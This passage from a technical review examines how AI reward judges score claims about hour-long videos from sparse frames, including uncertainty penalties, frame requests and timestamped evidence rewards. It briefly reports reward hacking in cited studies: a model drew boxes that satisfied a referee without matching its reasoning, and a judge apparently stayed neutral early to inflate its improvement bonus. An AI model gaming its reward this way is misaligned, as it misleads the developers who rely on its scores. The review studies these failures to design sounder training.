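Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A larger spread moves the probability towards 50%, which allows for inconsistent human ratings. A video judge trained this way might also learn to widen the spread when its frames miss the deciding moment, because it would predict people's preferences less accurately then. *Joint Reward Modeling* works with images, so it doesn't test this.

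Another approach is to compare several judges. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained two scoring layers on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, so comparing judges can expose doubtful verdicts that benchmark scores don't show. Comparison helps less when all the judges receive the same frames. If three judges see the office at 41:00 and 41:20, and each rejects whatever it can't confirm, they will agree that the red-coat claim is false.

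*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating uncertainty in text reward models and found that the model's size and initialization mattered most. It studies uncertainty that comes from limited human feedback. More ratings would reduce that uncertainty, but they wouldn't let a video judge check claims about footage it did not see.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model's uncertainty can also show in how much its answers vary. Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoHEDGE*, asked models the same question repeatedly, about a clean clip and about copies with altered colours and added noise. They grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the share of probability in each group, s_j. The semantic entropy is then:

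−Σ s_j log s_j

It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. RadFlag, a simpler measure, is the share of repeated answers whose meaning differs from that of the model's baseline answer. VASE also uses the altered clips, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of answers before calculating the entropy:

VASE = entropy of softmax(s_clean + (s_clean − s_noisy))

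Gautam and colleagues tested these measures on 1,460 questions about soccer clips lasting three to six seconds. For a model fine-tuned on soccer, VASE ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one at most 67% of the time. Semantic entropy and RadFlag did so 49% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are right.

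VideoHEDGE measures how reliable an answering model is, but a developer could apply the same idea to a judge's verdicts. Altering colours wouldn't reveal missing footage, because the judge would still see the same moments. In a separate test, Gautam and colleagues varied the number of frames from 4 to 30, and the fine-tuned model still got between 860 and 893 of 1,460 event questions right. In clips this short, four evenly spaced frames are at most about a second and a half apart, so few events could fall between them.

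A judge that runs several times on an hour-long video would need frames from different moments each time. Suppose a judge with 180 frames runs five times, with the frames shifted by four seconds each time. One run includes a frame from 41:12, which shows the woman with the folder, and the other four miss the incident. A measure of agreement would count this split as doubt, and a majority vote could throw out the only verdict based on evidence. If all five runs had missed the incident, they might have agreed on the judge's default verdict and looked certain.

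The one informed verdict should outweigh the four uninformed ones, but the judge's output has to show which verdict was based on evidence. The five runs process 900 frames in total, and a judge that could take all 900 at once would have the frame from 41:12 without any voting.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) says that a model that abstains below a confidence threshold should become less confident when the evidence gets worse, for example when it receives fewer frames. Otherwise, it may still answer when it lacks the evidence, despite the threshold. A developer could check a judge in the same way, by removing the frames that settle claims with known timestamps and seeing whether its confidence falls. The results with black images, where most judges kept much of their original score, suggest that many would fail this check.

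### How doubt enters the reward

A judge that can return "undetermined" still needs a rule for scoring that verdict. CuRe, from Gao and colleagues, uses the strict default. Other rules depend on how uncertain the judge is, and can subtract a penalty from the score, shrink the score towards zero or drop the claim.

Suppose the judge has the frames from 41:00 and 41:20 and gives the red-coat claim a 70% chance of being true. On the scale from −1 to +1, the claim's expected score is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The standard deviation is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.92. If the developer subtracts half the standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty, the score falls to −0.06.

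The answering model's footage shows the woman taking the folder, and the model's claim is correct. The claim now scores below the generic answer's 0.3 only because the judge's frames don't include that moment.

The effect on average rewards, at 15% coverage and with the same judge, is:

| Rule for claims the judge did not see | Score when unseen | Specific claim, right 90% of the time | Fabrication | Generic answer |
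|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the expected score | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Halve it | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Subtract half the standard deviation | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Drop the claim | None | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

Subtracting the penalty puts the fabrication well below the generic answer, but the honest specific claim also falls below the generic answer. Halving the score brings the specific claim almost level with the generic answer. Shrinking the score to zero would give the neutral default, which favours the generic answer at this coverage. The gap between honest claims and fabrications stays at 0.27 under the first three rules. Dropping unseen claims widens the gap but leaves most one-claim answers without a score.

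Penalties for uncertainty make more sense when the judge is unsure because an answer is unlike anything in its training data than when it has too few frames. *RewardUQ* mentions the hope that uncertainty estimates can reduce overoptimization, in which a model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. A penalty lowers the reward for such answers. But a judge with too few frames should be unsure about nearly every brief event, so the same penalty discourages the answering model from mentioning them.

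A safer rule would reduce the influence of the whole group of answers. If the judge can check few of the claims in a group of eight answers against its frames, the developer could multiply all eight GRPO advantages by 0.1. Specific and generic answers would then lose influence equally. The developer would have to apply this factor after GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, because the division would cancel it if it were applied to the rewards themselves. With this rule, though, the model would learn little from questions about brief events.

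*VL-Calibration* (2026) also adjusts advantages, but token by token. It trains models to output separate confidence scores for perception and reasoning, which it combines into an overall confidence score. One part of the reward is −(confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 or 0. If the answer is wrong, the method increases the penalty on tokens with low visual certainty, to discourage blind guesses, and reduces it on tokens with high visual certainty.

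*VL-Calibration* uses the answering model's certainty, which helps when that model has seen more than the judge. If a judge wrongly rejected the red-coat claim, an answering model that had clearly seen the woman would lose less. But the rule would equally protect a model that was certain of something it had misread. *VL-Calibration* also needs an answer key.

### Rewards for well-placed confidence

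A judge can also reward an answering model for expressing uncertainty when it is warranted. *HumblePRM* (2026) is a judge that scores the steps of a model's reasoning about an image. Its training examples include reasoning with errors in perception, in calibration or in both, so it learns to assess the two separately. A model trained on its scores was about as accurate on clear images as one trained only on final answers, and considerably better at abstaining on ambiguous images.

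Most of the improvement was specific to ambiguous images, so the model did not simply refuse more often. The result also held for another model family and a larger model. This is encouraging evidence that a judge can reward abstention without causing needless refusals. But the judge could see that the images were ambiguous, whereas a video judge could mistake the absence of frames it was not shown for ambiguity in the footage and reward the wrong abstentions.

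*Let VLMs Grade Their Own Thoughts* removes the separate judge. It rewards a video model according to the probability of its answer after it has reasoned. For an answer of n tokens, the confidence is:

(product of the token probabilities)^(1/n)

With 16 frames, the trained model got 52.4% right on VideoMMMU, a benchmark of educational videos, compared with 47.7% after ordinary GRPO. On VideoMME, it got 58.4%, compared with 57.0%. This training method avoids the problem of a judge that sees fewer frames than the answering model, but confidence can come from coherent reasoning as well as from the footage.

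In one of the paper's own tests, a text model, DeepSeek V3, received the questions and the trained model's reasoning but no video. On MVBench it gave the same answer as the video model 95.5% of the time but was correct only 63.5% of the time. So in at least 32% of cases, the reasoning led both models to the same wrong answer. Rewarding confidence could also reinforce detailed, coherent accounts of events that never happened.

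### Requesting the missing frames

VR-Thinker, which judges generated videos and can request frames, uses its uncertainty to decide whether to look again. After each round of reasoning, it gives a provisional verdict with a confidence level. To save memory, it normally keeps requested frames for only one round, then relies on a written summary of what they showed.

Wang and colleagues compared it with another judge that reasons in writing, UnifiedReward-Think, at several frame budgets. The accuracy figures exclude ties:

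| Judge | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think, 8 frames | 80.4% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 5.4 s |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 32 frames | 81.0% | 79.8% | 72.5% | 10.3 s |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 256 frames | 79.8% | 78.7% | 73.1% | Out of memory |
| VR-Thinker, frames on request | 82.3% | 80.5% | 75.6% | 7.6 s |

VR-Thinker was more accurate than the other judge at every frame budget, and faster than that judge was with 32 frames. Differences in training may explain some of its lead. In a more direct test, random frames from the same videos replaced the ones VR-Thinker requested, and accuracy dropped clearly, so the choice of frames matters as well as their number.

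Requests also helped more with longer videos. On the longest tenth of GenAI-Bench, VR-Thinker scored 81.4%, less than a point below its overall result, while UnifiedReward-Think, with eight frames, dropped from 80.4% overall to 76.4%. But these videos are much shorter than an office recording, and finding a three-second event in an hour of footage is much harder. One of the longer groups in VideoGen-RewardBench has about 173 frames per video, or roughly seven seconds at 24 frames per second.

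### Teaching a judge when to look

Wang and colleagues had to discourage VR-Thinker from guessing during its own training. If a judge chooses between "first", "second" and "tie", it can be right by luck without finding the deciding evidence. They estimate the share of such lucky verdicts from the judge's accuracy, p, and the number of possible verdicts, N:

lucky share = (1 − p) / (N − 1)

If a judge chooses among three verdicts and is right 70% of the time, an estimated 15% of its verdicts are correct guesses. VR-Thinker gives separate verdicts on three qualities and an overall verdict, which makes 81 possible combinations and lowers the estimate to about 0.4%. The formula assumes that a judge without evidence picks at random from all 81. Verdicts on different qualities of the same video probably tend to agree, so the true share is likely to be higher. A developer could still apply the idea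 to answers about footage by requiring a correct verdict on each claim as well as on the whole answer.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded VR-Thinker for improving its verdict after seeing more frames. A moderate bonus raised accuracy, but a larger one did not help further. They suggest that the judge learned to stay neutral at first so that a firm verdict later would count as a bigger improvement. An "undetermined" verdict that triggers another look could create the same problem if the training reward depends on how much the judge improves.

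The judge also sometimes looked for evidence that did not exist. In one example, the prompt specified a girl walking, but one of the videos showed only an empty street. VR-Thinker requested more of the skipped frames in case she appeared in them. Wang and colleagues report that this rarely changes the verdict but wastes time. It could waste much more in an hour-long video, because a judge trying to refute "a woman in a red coat takes the blue folder" could keep searching for her until it had seen the whole recording.

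### What a second look would cost for the red coat

A claim that names a time takes far fewer tokens to check. The judge could request ten frames, one per second, from 41:06 to 41:15. About three would fall within the incident, which might be enough to show whether the woman is picking the folder up or putting it down. At 500 tokens per frame, the check would use 5,000 tokens. Watching the whole hour at the same rate would use 1.8 million, 360 times as many.

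The judge's coverage of the claim would then be close to 100%, and the default credit would hardly matter. The judge could still misread the frames. If the claim gave no time, the judge would also have to search the video, which often failed in PlaylistEval.

Specific answers also need more second looks than generic ones. A judge can check "People move around an office" without further frames, while an answer with ten brief events may need ten requests. If the developer allows only five, the judge gives the default credit to at least half of the events. *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) trains an answering model with a reward for reliable evidence and a penalty for resource-intensive tools. A judge trained in the same way might learn not to check a three-second event, unless the developer kept the penalty small.

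Some systems look harder at the frames they already have. In ReAgent-V, from Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *ReAgent-V*, a critic reviews an answer and, if it is unsatisfied, writes follow-up questions. It then runs tools such as text recognition and object detection and produces a score and a report, which the answering model uses to revise its answer. The tools run on frames that the system selected earlier, with the score:

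frame score = similarity to the question × entropy of the frame / total entropy

Entropy here measures how varied a frame's colours are. The score favours visually rich frames that match the question, so frames showing the folder might not score highly for a general question about the afternoon. If the selected frames come from 41:00 and 41:20, the critic can read a label on the folder but can't tell who took it.

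Removing the review lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.4 points across four models and three benchmarks. Selecting frames raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.0 points and made the system faster.

Zhou and colleagues also used the critic's scores to choose training data, keeping questions that scored below 5 out of 10 because they seemed harder. GRPO on these 52,000 examples gave slightly better results than on 116,000 unselected ones. But a low score may also mean that the frames lack the answer, so on long recordings this filter could select questions the model can only guess at.

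### Claims that carry timestamps

Requiring a time for each claim tells a judge where to look. It also prevents an answering model from protecting a fabrication by leaving out when the event happened. The semantic evidence reward from Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, works with claims of this kind. While reasoning, the answering model has to name an object, draw a box around it and give a time. A second model, the referee, looks at the sampled frame nearest to that time and at a crop of the box. The reward for one claim is:

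exp(−(τ − t)² / (2 × 2²)) × r × ℓ

Here τ is the claimed time and t the time of the nearest frame, both in seconds. The referee knows the correct answer and gives a grade r for whether the crop supports it, while ℓ measures how well the box fits the object. Both r and ℓ range from 0 to 1. Because they are multiplied, a tight box around an irrelevant object scores low, as does a huge box that contains the right one.

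The first factor discounts claims far from any sampled frame. A claim keeps 61% of its score if it is two seconds from the nearest one and 4% if it is five seconds away. Xia and colleagues have good reason to do this, since the answering model receives only those same frames and a claim about a moment between them describes something it was not shown.

The discount would do harm if the answering model had watched more closely than the judge. If the judge sees frames at 41:00 and 41:20, a true and precisely timed claim about 41:10 is ten seconds from both, so its score is multiplied by about 0.000004. If the judge's frames are 20 seconds apart throughout, a claim about a random moment keeps 25% of its score on average. The answering model could score higher by describing a folder on a desk at 41:00 than by reporting who took it ten seconds later.

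The remedy is to load a frame from the claimed time instead of using the nearest one in a fixed set. The distance is then close to zero, so the discount disappears. The referee would need only a few more frames per claim.

### What the evidence reward improved

The reward improved the model's use of evidence. On V-STAR, which tests whether a model can identify what happens in a video, when and where, adding the referee's grades raised answer accuracy from 60.0% to 61.6%. With questions in the benchmark's main order, the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones rose from 12.4% to 30.7%. The referee's scores also correlated fairly well with human ratings on 750 examples (0.71).

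But the model could exploit the referee. When correct answers and correct format had equal weights, doubling the weight on evidence cut the box overlap from 18.5% to 0.5%. Xia and colleagues think the model had learned to draw boxes that passed the referee's check but didn't fit the model's own reasoning. The best results came from giving correct answers four times the weight of evidence, and scoring those answers again requires an answer key.

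The reward also averages only the first three valid claims in each response, to save computation. A single safe claim can therefore score as well as three difficult ones. A model could also put its safest observations first and add unsupported details later. Scoring three randomly chosen claims would make adding those details riskier without more computation.

A timestamp is useful only if the judge checks what happened at that time. *CapRL++* (2026), which trains models to write captions, includes a reward for formatting timestamps correctly, so that training on other goals doesn't damage that format. A made-up time in the right format would earn this reward. The main reward comes from a text model that answers questions using only the caption, so a made-up time would lower the main reward only if one of the questions depended on it.

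### Resolving doubts before writing the final answer

The model that writes the answer can also look at the video again before a judge sees its work. *OACap* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts a video caption and then checks it for unsupported claims, contradictions, omissions and unclear timing. If the evidence it has already collected settles a problem, the system edits the text. Otherwise, it requests a close-up, denser frames from part of the video, or text recognition.

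The system records whether each piece of evidence is supported, conflicting or insufficient. When it runs out of budget or further searching is likely to add little, it hedges or omits the claims it couldn't resolve. In the office recording, it might detect that the folder disappears between two frames and load the twenty seconds that separate them. If a passer-by blocked the camera at 41:10, it could still report that someone removed the folder.

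This did not make captions less informative overall. When a text model answered questions about long videos from the captions alone, adding the system raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 67.0% with one small captioning model. On VCapsBench, the share of questions that the captions addressed rose for all five captioning models tested.

Shi and colleagues also scored captions against facts that people had verified. If P is the share of claims that are supported, C the weighted share of central facts that the caption includes and D the share of minor facts, the score is:

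0.8 × 2PC / (P + C) + 0.2 × D

The system raised this score, which runs from 0 to 100, by 1.9, 5.2 and 20.8 points for three captioning models. The combined score doesn't show how often the system hedged or omitted a true claim. Half of the videos in this test were shorter than 15 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about brief events in hour-long recordings.

A later judge could undo some of this care if it penalizes words like "possibly" and rarely notices omissions. Training on its scores would then teach the system to omit every claim it can't resolve.

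### Costs and tests for lost detail

These systems do different jobs on different hardware, so their costs give only a rough idea of what a developer would pay.

| System | Main extra cost | Was it tested for loss of detail? |
|---|---|---|
| VideoHEDGE | Up to 21 answers per question, plus time to group them | No; it trains no model |
| VR-Thinker | 7.6 s per comparison, against 5.4 s for a similar judge with 8 frames | No; it rates generated videos |
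| ReAgent-V | 21 to 80 s per question for the whole system | No; only for accuracy on benchmark questions |
| Semantic evidence reward | Two referee passes per claim, up to six per response | No; only for correct answers and location of evidence |
| OACap | Repeated observations and model calls | Yes; captions covered more, not less |

VideoHEDGE's running time depends heavily on how it groups answers. Comparing every pair of answers with a language-inference model took more than 1,000 seconds in one of the larger settings, while comparing numerical representations of the answers took at most 135 seconds and detected errors about as well for the soccer model.

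The semantic evidence reward adds computation only during training, because the finished model doesn't use the referee. With four sampled responses, each training question needs up to 24 referee passes.

OACap has the best evidence that it avoids losing detail, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with evenly spaced frames using the same amount of computation. Some of its improvement may come from seeing more of the video rather than from choosing the right parts to look at.

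Their check of the scoring formula would also work as a simple test of a judge. They edited captions of 300 short videos in several ways. Adding about 20% more correct detail raised the average score from 0.93 to 0.97, and adding invented detail lowered it to 0.88. Deleting central facts also lowered it to 0.88, and deleting minor ones lowered it to 0.90.

A developer could make the same edits to descriptions of long recordings, editing only details of events that last a few seconds, and have a judge score the descriptions using different numbers of frames. If the judge stopped rewarding correct details when given fewer frames, or began to prefer the versions with facts deleted, training on its scores would probably teach a model to be vague. This test would require no training runs and would show whether a penalty for uncertainty or a second look had changed the judge's preference.
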